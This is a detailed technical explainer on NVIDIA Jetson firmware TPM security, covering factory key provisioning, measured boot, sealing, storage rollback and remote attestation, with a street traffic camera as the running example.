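NVIDIA's procedure generates KDK0 outside the chip. The tool kdk_gen.py runs on an ordinary Linux computer and writes an unencrypted text file that lists each device's manufacturer number, serial number and KDK0 on one line. Another tool uses this file to calculate each device's EPS and endorsement keys and to create certificate requests. The factory then burns KDK0 into the chip and writes the blob with the certificates to storage.

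This lets the manufacturer prepare certificates for thousands of cameras before any of them is switched on, and the cameras need no connection to the certificate authority. But for a time, the production computer holds everything needed to imitate them. NVIDIA calls for a secure environment with a hardware security module, and says the manufacturer should discard KDK0 once it has created the fuse data, the endorsement key and the certificate.

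The manufacturer has to delete each device's configuration file as well as the list, because the fuse tool copies the device's KDK0 from the list into that file. An optional test described in the older edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* writes the EPS itself to a text file, which the manufacturer also has to delete. Backups of the production computer may contain all of these.

An employee who kept a copy of the KDK0 list would also need a camera's Device_SN and EPS_Seed to compute its endorsement key. In NVIDIA's design, the manufacturer keeps both values in a database, so an employee with the list and access to the database could compute the key. They could then load it into a software TPM on a laptop and present the camera's real certificate. Nothing in the certificate or the camera would show that the key had been copied.

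The certificate authority cannot rule this out either. NVIDIA requires the authority to check that a key resides in an fTPM before certifying the key, and suggests checking the signature on the certificate request. But in this procedure the production computer signs the request, possibly before the camera has started, so a valid signature shows only that the computer had the private key.

The risk grows if several cameras share a KDK0. NVIDIA's older guide requires a different KDK0 for every device, but the newer one requires only that the combination of KDK0 and Device_SN be unique. The kdk_gen.py script has an option to give a whole batch the same KDK0. The cameras still get different endorsement keys, because their serial numbers and EPS_Seeds differ. But anyone who learned KDK0 from one camera could compute Silicon_ID for all the others using their serial numbers, which by default appear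 in the name on each camera's certificate.

Discarding KDK0 also makes it harder to replace the endorsement key. If the manufacturer later wants a new one, for example after the change to the RSA code, it can no longer calculate the key on its own computer. It has to get the new public key from the camera and find another way to establish that the camera is genuine. A manufacturer might keep KDK0 to avoid this, but a copy would then remain outside the device for as long as the camera is in use.

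A device can also generate its own secret. According to Samsung's *Root of Trust*, the phone creates its device key in the factory with its own hardware random number generator. If this works as described, there is no list of keys to steal. Buyers still have to trust Samsung's account, but an employee who wanted the keys would have to tamper with the production process instead of copying a file.

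NVIDIA plans an *online* method, which the current release does not support. The camera and the certificate authority would exchange messages, and the authority would check the camera's identity before issuing the certificate. KDK0 would probably still come from the factory's list, because the authority would identify the camera with public keys calculated from KDK0.

For the street camera, the claim that no other copies of the key exist depends on what the maker did on one day in the factory. The operator can ask who ran the production computer, whether an independent party witnessed the deletion and whether each camera has its own KDK0, but can't check the answers by testing the camera later.

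### What software can read

The claim that keys cannot be read out is strongest for those held in fuses. Software cannot read KDK0 or OemK1 from their keyslots, but someone with laboratory equipment may be able to extract them by other means.

The claim is weaker for the endorsement key, which identifies the camera to the operator. OP-TEE calculates the EPS in secure memory, and the fTPM keeps a permanent copy. NVIDIA says the fTPM should be a "black box" that offers only the standard TPM commands, which keeps Linux from requesting the EPS. A flaw in OP-TEE or the fTPM could still expose the EPS, and an attacker who copied it would still have the camera's identity after an update fixed the flaw.

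The keys in the blob are more exposed. The pseudo trusted application that opens the blob has two commands that return a key derived from the one in the blob, and a third that returns the original. NVIDIA advises against using the third because the original key leaves the pseudo trusted application. Only user-mode trusted applications can call these commands, so Linux programs cannot use them directly.

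This restriction depends on who can install trusted applications. If the maker has left the published development key in place, an intruder's own trusted application can request the original keys and pass them to Linux. The blob's keys could then be read out and used for unapproved purposes, even though the fuses and keyslots worked correctly.

### Requests from a compromised Linux

If the maker has replaced the development key, only approved trusted applications can run. An intruder who controls Linux then cannot read the keys held in fuses, but can still send requests to those applications.

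NVIDIA's sample application hwkey-agent encrypts and decrypts data for Linux programs without giving them the key. This protects a file if someone steals the disk, because the key is not on it, but an intruder with root on the running device can send the encrypted file to hwkey-agent and get the contents back.

Signing has the same weakness. A trusted application that signs whatever Linux sends is a *signing oracle*, a service that lets someone obtain signatures without having the key. The application that signs the camera's vehicle counts is close to one, because it cannot check the counts. The fTPM also takes its commands from Linux, through a driver. The TPM's owner can set a password for some commands, but if a program on the camera needs the password, an intruder with root can find it too.

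An intruder with access to a signing oracle can have false counts signed during the break-in. They can also have counts signed for future dates and send them after losing access, unless each message must contain something they could not have known in advance. They can even set up a laptop that poses as the camera and forwards every request to the real one, so that the laptop's answers carry valid signatures although it has no key.

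Keeping the key unreadable still limits the damage. With a copy of the key, an intruder could sign anything on any computer for as long as the operator accepted that key. An intruder who can only send requests needs access to the camera for every new signature and can get only the types of signature that the trusted application offers. Once the maker removes the intruder, the operator can keep using the same key.

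The maker can restrict the application so that it accepts only counts in a fixed format, adds a sequence number that Linux cannot set, and refuses to sign two different totals for the same hour. The intruder could then get at most one false total signed for each hour, and none for an hour whose genuine total had already been signed. The maker should also use separate keys for separate purposes. Otherwise an intruder could try to pass off a signed vehicle count as a signed statement about the camera's software.

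Limiting when a key is available also helps. NVIDIA's disk encryption application generates its passphrase for Linux during start-up, when the camera has to unlock its disk, so an intruder who breaks in hours later is too late to request it. But Kaiser's attack came early enough to recover the disk encryption key.

Samsung's Warranty Bit makes keys unavailable after the phone has run an unapproved kernel. But if an intruder exploits a bug in an approved kernel, the bit may stay unset because the phone started with approved software. The keys then remain available, and the intruder can use them through the same requests as any legitimate program.

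## Measured boot and the firmware TPM

Secure boot keeps unsigned software from starting, but it does not record which signed software started. A camera running release 39.2.0, which has the flaw that Kaiser found, passes the same checks as one running the repaired 39.2.1. *Measured boot* adds this record by having each stage of start-up hash the next stage and store the hash, whether or not anyone has approved that software. According to Trusted Firmware-A's *Interaction between Measured Boot and an fTPM (PoC)*, the purpose is to let someone attest the device's security state later.

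Like the attested booting that Shen and colleagues describe, measured boot doesn't stop a device from starting when a hash is bad, so a camera still needs secure boot to refuse bad software on its own. If a modified kernel could overwrite its own hash with the approved one, the boot record would be worthless. A TPM prevents this by keeping the hashes in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which no software can set to a value of its choice.

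### Extending a register

A TPM has 24 PCRs, numbered 0 to 23, and most of them start at zero after a restart. Software can change one only by *extending* it with a new hash, the digest:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

The TPM appends the digest to the register's old value, hashes the result and replaces the old value with that hash. One 32-byte register can therefore represent a digest list of any length.

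As an example with small numbers, suppose extend(p, m) = (31p + m) mod 1000, where "mod 1000" keeps the last three digits. The register begins at 0, and the device starts three programs with measurements 412, 87 and 305.

| Measurements in order | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412, 87, 305 | 412 | 859 | 934 |
| 87, 412, 305 | 87 | 109 | 684 |
| 413, 87, 305 | 413 | 890 | 895 |

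Swapping the first two programs changes the final value from 934 to 684, and changing the first measurement by 1 gives 895.

The toy formula is insecure because anyone can solve it backwards. An attacker whose modified program has left the register at 890 can calculate 31 × 890 = 27,590 and see that a third measurement of 344 gives 934, the approved value. With SHA-256, the attacker would have to find a digest that produces the approved value when hashed together with the current one. No known method is much better than guessing, which would take around 2^256 attempts.

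In the NVIDIA forum thread *Access ftpm pcr registers*, arulpandiyan.vadivel reported that PCR7 on a Jetson Orin Nano held a value beginning 65CAF8DD. One extend command from Linux changed it to a value beginning 272217BB, and after a restart it was back at 65CAF8DD. The developer asked NVIDIA how to store a value permanently, which PCRs don't allow. UEFI had measured the same configuration at each start and arrived at the same result, which makes the register useful as a record of the start.

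### How the fTPM receives hashes from before it starts

On a Jetson Orin, these registers belong to the firmware TPM (fTPM). *fTPM*, a 2016 paper by Microsoft researchers, described the original design and showed how to build a TPM 2.0 in software on TrustZone. TrustZone protects the processor and memory but does not supply secure storage, so the researchers had to find it elsewhere. NVIDIA announced that it had brought the fTPM to Jetson with JetPack 6.1, a release of its software package, so that makers could have these functions without buying a separate chip. NVIDIA's fTPM uses the reference code of the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard.

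NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processors have a similar fTPM application, which runs only when a command arrives, according to the company's *fTPM over OP-TEE*. An fTPM of this kind cannot inspect the camera's software by itself. It records the hashes that other programs send.

The fTPM is an *early* trusted application, which means that its code is part of the OP-TEE image instead of a file in a Linux directory, so an intruder on Linux cannot replace it. Even so, MB2 and OP-TEE have to start before the fTPM can accept a command. Their hashes wait in an *event log*, a list in which each entry gives a PCR number and a digest. The sequence on Orin is as follows:

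1. MB1 loads MB2 and measures it.
2. MB2 measures the secure-world image, which contains Trusted Firmware-A and OP-TEE, and then UEFI. The digests go into the event log.
3. OP-TEE starts the fTPM, which goes through the log and extends PCR0 with each digest in order.
4. From then on, UEFI sends its own measurements to the fTPM with the extend command.

Step 3 has a weakness because the fTPM is part of the image whose hash it records. Only secure boot prevents a modified OP-TEE from running. If one did run, it could ignore the log and extend PCR0 with the approved digests. It would also receive the same endorsement key seed as the genuine image, since the derivation includes no hash of the software.

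PCR0 on a Jetson can reveal an outdated OP-TEE image that the maker once signed, because that image still records its own hash correctly. A malicious image signed with a stolen key could record a false hash, so PCR0 is not a reliable way to detect one.

### What the registers cover

| Register | What it covers | Which software measures it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | MB2, the secure-world image and UEFI | the boot software before UEFI |
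| PCR1 to PCR8 and some others | UEFI's variables, boot manager code and other start-up data | UEFI |
| PCR10 | files that Linux opens, if the maker has enabled this | the Linux kernel |

PCR0 does not include measurements of MB1 and PSC-BL1, the first programs to run after the boot ROM. NVIDIA treats both as extensions of the ROM and counts them as part of the root of trust for measurement. An operator who sees the expected PCR0 value is therefore still assuming that MB1 measured MB2 correctly.

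The camera's maker can calculate the expected PCR0 value without using the camera itself. NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* describes a script, ftpm_gen_measurement_list.py, that calculates it from the image files for MB2, the secure world and UEFI. The script prints separate values for SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512 because the fTPM keeps a separate set of registers for each hash function. On Jetson Thor, the script needs five files because the secure-world software comes in three parts.

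The script takes the finished images, which the maker has already signed and encrypted. Whoever builds a release can run the script the same day and give the operator the new value. An operator who doesn't want to rely on the maker's figure can ask for the images and run the script too, though a matching value only shows that the camera started those images, not what the code in them does.

This script doesn't cover UEFI's registers. For those, NVIDIA tells makers to decode the event log that Linux provides and save the result for later comparison. The log in Linux is an ordinary file, so an intruder with root could alter any copy before sending it. But the recipient can repeat the calculation from zero, and an altered log will not produce the register's value. In the toy example, a log that lists 412, 87 and 305 is credible only if the register holds 934.

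The log also helps an operator explain a mismatch. Intel points out that PCR7 combines several pieces of UEFI configuration, including whether Secure Boot is on, so the operator cannot tell from a wrong value alone which piece changed. Some registers contain measurements that change at every start, or that differ between devices with the same configuration. Comparing only the final values of these registers would cause false alarms, so the operator would need the log to pick out the entries that matter.

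The camera's vision model and its counting program start after all this. Linux can measure files with its *Integrity Measurement Architecture* (IMA), which normally extends PCR10. When arulpandiyan.vadivel turned it on, the kernel looked for a TPM 1.7 seconds into its start, found none and continued without one, although the fTPM was available later. IMA probably started before the fTPM's driver was ready. Its measurements were therefore not recorded in a PCR, and an intruder with root could have rewritten them. A maker who wants to measure the model file has to solve this timing problem first.

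### Registers that stay at zero

Measured boot can be off even when secure boot, disk encryption and the fTPM work. In early 2026, a developer reported this on an Orin Nano with burned fuses (nik01flink, *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*). The developer rebuilt OP-TEE with the fTPM and Trusted Firmware-A with measured boot. The fTPM eventually answered commands from Linux, but PCR0 to PCR16 were still zero after every start, and Linux had no event log. NVIDIA's support staff suggested updating the other boot software too, but the thread ends without a confirmed solution.

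An intruder can turn these zeros into the approved value. Root access on Linux is enough to send extend commands, as the PCR7 example showed. The approved digests are not secret, since they are in the event log of any camera on which measured boot works. The intruder can extend PCR0 with the three digests in the right order and obtain the value that NVIDIA's script predicts, provided PCR0 is still zero when Linux starts. In the toy example, someone who finds the register at 0 can enter 412, 87 and 305 and reach 934.

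This trick fails if the boot software has already extended PCR0, because no known digest will extend the current value to the approved one. The maker should therefore read PCR0 on finished cameras in the factory, before anyone else has access to them. The operator cannot tell remotely who extended the register.

In the same thread, NVIDIA's staff described a known fault in which only PCR0 to PCR7 kept their values through early start-up, so UEFI's measurements in PCR8 could disappear before Linux started. NVIDIA had a fix that saves and restores the registers up to PCR15. On an older release, the event log and the registers may disagree even if nobody has attacked the camera.

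### Sealing a key to the registers

The registers can also control access to a key without any outside party. To *seal* a key, a program sends it to the TPM with a policy, such as requiring PCR0 and PCR7 to have certain values. The TPM returns an encrypted file that only this TPM can open. When a program later requests the key, the TPM compares the current register values with the policy and releases the key only if they match.

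For the street camera, the maker could seal the key that decrypts the vision model to PCR7. If the contractor disabled UEFI's checks and started a modified kernel, PCR7 would change and the fTPM would not release the key. NVIDIA's hwkey-agent has no such condition on PCR7. Developers who asked NVIDIA about PCR7 wanted sealing for the same reason. arulpandiyan.vadivel wanted it for disk encryption, and sidalit, in *TPM support PCR in L4T UEFI Nvidia EDK2*, wanted to release secrets only under the right UEFI keys. Texas Instruments, which also makes Arm chips, has a guide to disk encryption with an fTPM in its *Linux SDK for AM62L*.

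Sealing a key to PCR0 involves a trade-off, because PCR0 changes with every update of OP-TEE or UEFI, and a key sealed to the old value stays locked after the update. The maker can avoid this by calculating the new PCR0 from the updated images and resealing the key to that value before the camera restarts. If the maker forgets to do this, or the update fails halfway, the camera cannot decrypt its model without a recovery key.

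A policy that uses only PCR7 causes less trouble but also protects less, because the register reflects UEFI's settings and keys more than the particular kernel. If the contractor reinstalled an old, validly signed kernel or initrd with a known flaw, PCR7 might not change, and the fTPM would then release the key to the vulnerable software.

Sealing also doesn't limit how often a program can request the key. An intruder who gains root after start-up finds the same register values as the start-up script did, and can request the key again. The maker can prevent this by having the script extend one of the policy's registers with an arbitrary number as soon as it has the key. The registers then no longer match the policy, and the fTPM won't release the key again until the device restarts. If Linux does the decryption, the key is still in Linux's memory, where an intruder with root may be able to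 find it.

### Storage that Linux can delete or roll back

The fTPM has to keep some data when the power is off, such as its seeds, its certificates and a count of wrong passwords. A TPM chip stores this data in its own memory, while the fTPM uses OP-TEE's secure storage. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Storage*, that storage provides confidentiality, integrity and *atomicity*, meaning that a write either completes or has no effect.

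By default, OP-TEE stores the data as encrypted files in the Linux file system. It numbers the files and lists them in another file, dirf.db. An intruder with root access cannot read the files, or change them without detection, but can delete them or replace the whole folder with an older copy. OP-TEE's *Secure storage* states that this setup does not protect against such a rollback. When a trusted application queries the level of rollback protection, OP-TEE returns 0.

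For example, rollback would let the contractor keep guessing the fTPM's password. A TPM normally locks after too many wrong attempts, but the contractor could copy the storage folder, use up the permitted guesses, restore the copy and restart the camera. This would return the count of wrong attempts to its earlier value.

Deleting the folder does limited harm to the camera's identity, because the fTPM can obtain the endorsement seed again and NVIDIA's start-up script reinstalls the certificates on any camera whose fTPM lacks them. But any keys sealed under the deleted data would be lost.

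A *replay-protected memory block* (RPMB), a small partition on an eMMC flash chip, prevents rollback. The chip shares a secret key with the secure world and keeps a counter of writes. Each write request needs a message authentication code that covers the data and the current counter. The counter then goes up, so the chip rejects a recorded request if it is sent again. For a read, OP-TEE sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in its authenticated answer so that Linux cannot supply an old answer.

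OP-TEE can leave its large files in Linux and keep only a hash of dirf.db in the RPMB, so an old copy of the folder will not match the hash. If dirf.db is missing while the RPMB still holds its hash, someone has tampered with the storage. OP-TEE used to create a new file in this case and fail at a later access. Carriere's *core*, a change to OP-TEE's source code, makes it report the tampering at once.

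Jetson Linux supports the RPMB on the AGX Orin series, which includes the street camera's module, but the maker has to turn it on. On nik01flink's board, from the cheaper Orin Nano series, OP-TEE printed an "insecure configuration" warning because it could not save the counter for its storage directory.

Linux can still block access to the RPMB. On BlueField-3, OP-TEE has no driver for the eMMC chip, so every request passes through tee-supplicant in Linux, which can drop the messages but cannot forge or replay them. *Secure Storage Service*, from the Trusted Services project for secure-world software, lists another option, a separate flash chip that only the secure world can reach. This would take Linux out of the path but require an extra part.

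This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. A bug report on a Snapcraft mailing list describes Jetson Orin devices running Ubuntu on which the fTPM failed with an error saying it was in lockout after a password attack. The actual cause was that OP-TEE's storage was unavailable, which made the fTPM's memory unavailable too. The fix was to start tee-supplicant before loading the fTPM driver. An operator who sees this message from a camera should check the start-up order before suspecting an attack.

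### A separate TPM chip

| | Jetson fTPM | Separate TPM chip |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | in the secure world on the main processor | on its own processor |
| What a break-in to OP-TEE gives | the keys and control of the registers | the ability to send commands |
| Storage | Linux files by default, with RPMB as an option on AGX Orin | inside the chip |
| Endorsement certificate | the device maker has to arrange it | the chip's manufacturer installs it |
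| Early measurements on Orin | included in NVIDIA's software | the maker has to add drivers |

The second row matters most because an attacker who takes over OP-TEE through a flaw in another trusted application also controls the fTPM. The attacker can read the endorsement seed from secure memory and change the registers directly, without the extend command. The fTPM's identity also depends on how OP-TEE is built. To check endorsement keys before shipping, a manufacturer can build OP-TEE with NVIDIA's test option CFG_JETSON_FTPM_HELPER_INJECT_EPS, which lets a program supply the seed from outside. NVIDIA warns against enabling it in production, because an fTPM that accepts an outside seed can be given any identity.

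With a separate chip, the same attacker could send false measurements from that moment on, but could not read the chip's keys or undo the entries the boot software had already made.

The chip's advantage over an fTPM is smaller for the first measurements. In *Measured Boot Implementation with OP-TEE and TF-A on Jetson Orin Nano*, NVIDIA advised nik01flink that OP-TEE on Orin itself needs a driver for the chip to copy the early event log into the chip's registers. A maliciously modified OP-TEE could then send the chip the approved hashes, just as it could deceive an fTPM. To prevent this, a program that runs before OP-TEE would have to write to the chip.

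A developer connected an Infineon SLB 9670 TPM chip to a Jetson Orin Nano. Linux recognised the chip, but after months of changes to Trusted Firmware-A, OP-TEE and the kernel, the boot process still recorded no measurements in its registers. NVIDIA staff wrote in 2025 that the company did not yet support separate TPM chips on Jetson.

This has since changed for the newer module, Jetson Thor. In June 2026 Infineon announced that it had integrated its SLB 9672 with Thor, and it offers a reference design. The chip is separate from the main processor and can hold the keys that decrypt AI models. It accepts only firmware updates that pass a check designed to resist quantum computers. Infineon plans to use quantum-resistant algorithms for the chip's other functions in the next generation. The announcement concerns Thor, so the maker of an Orin camera would still have to do the integration itself.

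Measured boot alone does not support Infineon's further claim that operators and regulators can verify "at any point in a system's operational life" that the software is unmodified. The registers record what software started, and they don't change if an intruder modifies a running program in memory.

Some buyers must choose a TPM by its certification. FIPS 140-3 is a US and Canadian government standard under which laboratories test cryptographic modules. In March 2026, mrorelmy asked about it in *Firmware TPM (fTPM)*. NVIDIA's staff replied that the Jetson fTPM follows the TPM 2.0 standard but is not FIPS 140-3 compliant, and that the company had no near-term plans to change this. Trusted Computing Group's *New TCG guidance to help protect sensitive data held in federal systems* gives September 2026 as the deadline for every cryptographic module in government operations to comply. A federal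 agency buying street cameras could not rely on the fTPM to meet that requirement. Infineon describes its chip as certified under FIPS and Common Criteria, an international scheme, but its announcement doesn't name the FIPS version, so the agency would have to look up the certificate.

A TPM chip's certification is little evidence that the rest of the camera is secure, because the chip stores whatever hashes the boot software sends it. The chip is also a separate part on the circuit board, connected by wires that someone with physical access to the camera can tap, whereas the fTPM has no such connection.

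### An update that changed the camera's identity

A firmware TPM (fTPM) is software, so its maker can replace it in a new release. Jetson Linux 38.4 replaced fTPM code based on revision 1.59 of the TPM specification with code based on revision 1.84, which generates a different RSA endorsement key from the same endorsement seed. After the update, a camera's RSA endorsement key can therefore stop matching its certificate.

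Each remedy NVIDIA suggests has a drawback. A maker who keeps the old fTPM has to maintain old code. Switching to the elliptic-curve key is probably the easiest, because NVIDIA's production tools already create a certificate for it, but the operator has to change which key it accepts for each camera. Issuing a new RSA certificate requires proving again, this time in the field, that the camera is genuine.

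The update also moves OP-TEE's storage folder from /data/tee to /var/lib/tee. Unless the maker moves the files or rebuilds the helper program with the old path, the fTPM will start without its old data, and keys the maker had sealed will stay locked. PCR0 also changes, as it does after any update of the secure-world image.

With a separate TPM chip, a Jetson Linux update would still change PCR0, but not the endorsement key or the root key for the sealed files, because the update doesn't replace the chip's firmware or memory. A maker who relies on the fTPM therefore has to test the identity on a sample camera before each major release and tell the operator in advance which keys and register values to expect.

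## Signed evidence and how a remote party checks it

To use the fTPM's record from another city, the operator needs a signed copy of it and a way to judge it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines common terms for this process. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334.

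### Evidence, endorsements, reference values and verdicts

*Evidence* is a set of claims that a device makes about its own state. An *endorsement* is a statement by another party, usually the manufacturer, that the device can produce reliable evidence. The certificate for the camera's endorsement key is an example. *Reference values* are the values, usually hashes, that approved software should produce. A *verdict* ("attestation result" in the RFC) is the outcome of judging the evidence using endorsements and reference values.

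| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the camera example |
|---|---|---|
| attester | produces evidence | the camera |
| endorser | vouches for the device and its keys | the maker |
| reference value provider | supplies the expected hashes | the maker, or the operator if it calculates them from the software images |
| verifier | judges the evidence and gives a verdict | a server that the operator runs |
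| relying party | acts on the verdict | the operator's traffic system |

The contractor owns the camera but has no role in the table, which suits the operator because the contractor is a possible attacker.

The verifier can also be a separate company. In the *passport model*, the camera gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the *background-check model*, the camera sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. If five city departments use the same counts, the passport model means that none of them has to keep hashes for every software release, but the verdict they rely on may be a week old.

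Birkholz and colleagues also point out that a TPM doesn't collect claims itself, so the TPM and the software that sends it measurements produce the evidence together. On the Jetson, that software includes MB1, which the operator has to take on trust because no register holds a measurement of it.

### A standard format for claims

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) standardised a format for evidence and verdicts. An EAT is a signed list of named claims, written as text (JSON) or compact binary (CBOR). The paper's simplest example has five claims: a nonce, a device identifier, a manufacturer number, the software name "Acme IoT OS" and the version 3.1.4. Other standard claims cover software measurements, the number of restarts and whether the debugging port is disabled.

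The general format makes no claim mandatory. A *profile* can specify which claims a token needs for a particular use. Without one, a correctly signed token may lack the claim the operator cares about. The standard also sets no minimum level of security. Some devices keep the signing key in a TPM, while others protect it only with simple software. Two tokens with the same claims can therefore differ greatly in how trustworthy they are, and the operator needs the endorsement to tell them apart.

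### Why a TPM uses two keys

A standard endorsement key (EK) can only decrypt, so the TPM creates a separate *attestation key* (AK) to sign its *quotes*, which are statements of PCR values.

One reason is privacy. If a laptop signed every quote with its EK, any two companies that received its quotes could tell they were dealing with the same laptop. A TPM can instead create many AKs and use a different one for each company. This kind of privacy matters less for a street camera, because its operator wants to recognise it.

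The other reason is to prevent forged quotes. A standard AK is *restricted*, meaning it signs only data the TPM has produced or checked. Every quote starts with a fixed marker, and the TPM won't use a restricted key to sign outside data that starts with this marker. An intruder with root on Linux therefore can't write a false quote and have the fTPM sign it.

A new AK has no certificate, so the operator has to establish that it belongs to the same TPM as the certified EK:

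1. The camera sends its EK certificate and a description of the AK, including its public key and its restrictions.
2. The operator's server checks the certificate. It encrypts a random secret for the EK and ties the secret to a hash of the AK's description.
3. The fTPM decrypts the secret and releases it only if it holds an AK with exactly that description.
4. The camera returns the secret, and the server records the AK under the camera's serial number.

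This procedure relies on the EK being secret. A factory employee with a copy could complete all four steps on a laptop, using a software TPM modified to ignore the AK's restrictions and sign any quote.

### One exchange, from nonce to decision

Suppose the operator checks the camera every morning.

1. **Nonce.** The verifier sends a fresh 32-byte random number and asks for PCR0 and PCR7.
2. **Quote.** A Linux program passes the request to the fTPM, which signs the nonce together with a hash of the two registers. The quote also includes the TPM's clock and its count of restarts:

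   quote = marker ‖ nonce ‖ clock ‖ restarts ‖ H(PCR0 ‖ PCR7)

   signature = Sign(AK, quote)

3. **Event log.** Linux sends the quote, the signature, the register values and the event log. The quote contains only a hash of the registers, so the verifier needs the values as well.
4. **Certificate check.** The verifier looks up the AK recorded for this camera, confirms that nobody has revoked it or the EK certificate behind it, and checks the signature.
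5. **Comparison.** The verifier checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the register values produce the hash in the quote. It then recalculates the registers from the log and compares the log's entries with the reference values.
6. **Verdict.** If everything matches, the verifier reports that the camera started the approved release with the expected UEFI settings.
7. **Decision.** The traffic system applies its own rules. For example, it might accept counts from the previous release for two weeks while cameras update, and reject them after that.

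The comparison in step 5 can fail in two ways. In the toy formula from the previous section, the approved measurements 412, 87 and 305 produce 934. Suppose the quote covers a register value of 895 instead. If the log lists 413, 87 and 305, those measurements produce 895, so the operator can believe the log and investigate the first program. If the log lists 412, 87 and 305, those measurements produce 934, which doesn't match the register. Someone may have altered the log, and the operator can't tell from it which program changed.

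Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran the central steps on a software TPM, with one register holding a stand-in for an AI model's measurement. A fresh quote with the expected register values passed. When Sokolov changed the model's measurement, the signature remained valid but the comparison with the expected values failed. An old quote sent in answer to a new nonce failed the freshness check. The test shows that the logic works, but the minimal verifier didn't check endorsements, so it couldn't have distinguished the software TPM from a real one.

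The remote party can also use the check to decide whether to release a secret. RFC 9334 describes a manufacturer that keeps the decryption key for a machine learning model on its own server and sends it only to devices that pass the check. Sealing the key to the fTPM's registers has a similar effect without a server, but a server can also start refusing a software version once someone finds a flaw in it.

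### OP-TEE's own attestation service

OP-TEE can also produce evidence without a TPM. In *Remote Attestation on Arm TrustZone OP-TEE with VERAISON Verifier*, Suzaki (2025) describes a pseudo trusted application that the OP-TEE project merged into its code on 22 November 2024. The pseudo trusted application hashes a trusted application and signs the result in a form that Veraison, an open-source verifier, accepts. OP-TEE already had a simple attestation mechanism, but Suzaki considered it inadequate for remote attestation.

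The project's guide, *OP-TEE Remote Attestation with VERAISON Verification*, describes a complete attestation run. A Linux program contacts the relying party, which opens a session with Veraison and returns a 32-byte nonce. The program passes the nonce to a trusted application, which calls the attestation service. The service computes the SHA-256 hash of the trusted application's code, puts the hash and the nonce into a 310-byte token, and signs it. The relying party forwards the token to Veraison, which finds the matching public key, checks the signature, compares the hash with its reference value, and returns a verdict.

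The token follows a profile of EAT that Arm designed for its Platform Security Architecture. *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token*, published by the RFC Editor, describes a device whose bootloader measures the software it loads and stores the results for the attestation service to sign. The token in the OP-TEE guide has the same format, but its software list contains only the trusted application.

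| | TPM quote on Jetson | OP-TEE attestation service |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | MB2, the secure-world image, UEFI and its settings | the code of one trusted application |
| Leaves out | trusted applications loaded from Linux's disk | the boot software, OP-TEE itself and Linux |
| Signing key | an AK tied to a certified EK | by default, a key inside the OP-TEE image |
| Vision model in Linux | only if Linux measures it into a PCR | not covered |

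A quote and a token could complement each other, since the quote can identify the OP-TEE image and the token can identify an application running on it. Used alone, the OP-TEE service produces a token that contains a measurement of the application but not of OP-TEE, so a modified OP-TEE could sign the approved hash for any application. Suzaki plans to add confirmation of secure boot for this reason. Mao and Chang likewise criticise the service for covering only individual application binaries.

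Suzaki also warns that an attacker can read the private signing key from the device's boot storage, because it is part of the program file. The guide now offers an alternative on NXP's i.MX 8M Plus board, whose cryptographic unit can generate a key and encrypt it so that software can never read the private half. That key stops working when the board loses power, so someone would have to register a new one each time. The guide also explains how to import an existing key, but a copy may then remain on the computer that created it. Either way, someone copies the public key into Veraison's database by hand, and the token doesn't prove that the private key came from the hardware unit.

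### A valid signature without secure memory

Suzaki's team tested the service on QEMU, a program that emulates a computer, and on a Raspberry Pi 3. Neither prevents an attacker from reading OP-TEE's memory.

OP-TEE's *Raspberry Pi 3* warns that OP-TEE on this board "IS NOT SECURE". The processor has TrustZone's exception levels, but the board lacks the hardware for secure boot and secure memory. Trusted Firmware-A's *Raspberry Pi 3* explains that all the memory in use is ordinary memory, accessible from both the secure and normal worlds. Its memory map labels one region "Secure DRAM" only to imitate a secure platform. Despite this label, Linux on the board can read OP-TEE's memory, including any signing key there.

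QEMU is useful for development and can emulate the separation between worlds, but the emulated secure memory is ordinary memory on the host computer, so whoever controls the host can read it. OP-TEE's *Security scope* assumes that the memory assigned to OP-TEE is trustworthy, and excludes open development hardware from its security reports.

Even so, in the guide's example Veraison gave the emulator its best overall rating, "affirming". It rated eight aspects of the device separately and affirmed five. One was the hardware, which was registered as a "RoadRunner" made by "ACME" and, according to Veraison, had passed the checks that show it is genuine. Another was isolation, which Veraison's output described as running encrypted in a trusted execution environment that the operating system cannot see into. A third was that only approved programs had loaded during and after start-up, although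 the service had measured just one application.

The token contained no measurements of the hardware or its memory. Veraison must have based these ratings on the registered key and on general assumptions about devices that use this format. Those assumptions may be reasonable for a certified chip, but here the key belonged to an emulator. The emulator and the i.MX board use the same built-in test key, so a verifier can't tell from a valid signature which of them produced it.

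The operator should therefore ask who registered the key and what that person knew about the hardware, because the endorsement depends on that knowledge and a verdict of "affirming" may not show how much the endorser checked.

### Leaked Android attestation keys

If the signature verifies, the device is usually in the state it reports. This inference assumes that nobody else has the device's signing key, and that assumption has failed on Android phones.

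An Android app's server can request proof that a key is stored in a phone's secure hardware and that the phone started approved software. The phone returns a certificate signed by its attestation key. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers to check the chain of certificates up to its root. For phones that launched with Android 8.0 or later, Google supplied *batch* keys, which manufacturers had to install in the factory (Google, 2019). Many phones share each batch key so that it can't identify an individual owner.

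The manufacturer receives the keys and certificates in a file called a *keybox*. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how these files leak from the production process. Someone with a leaked keybox can run a modified operating system on a phone and still sign an answer with the leaked key, including the server's fresh challenge and falsely reporting that the phone's software is approved. The signature is valid, the challenge is correct, and the certificates lead to Google's root, so every cryptographic check passes even though the phone isn't in the state described.

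Google's remedy was *revocation*. It publishes information on revoked keys, and servers should reject any answer whose chain contains one. Google listed accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction as reasons to revoke a key. It replaced its original revocation system, which had proved too inflexible. Revocation works only after someone discovers the leak, and only if the server checks for revoked keys.

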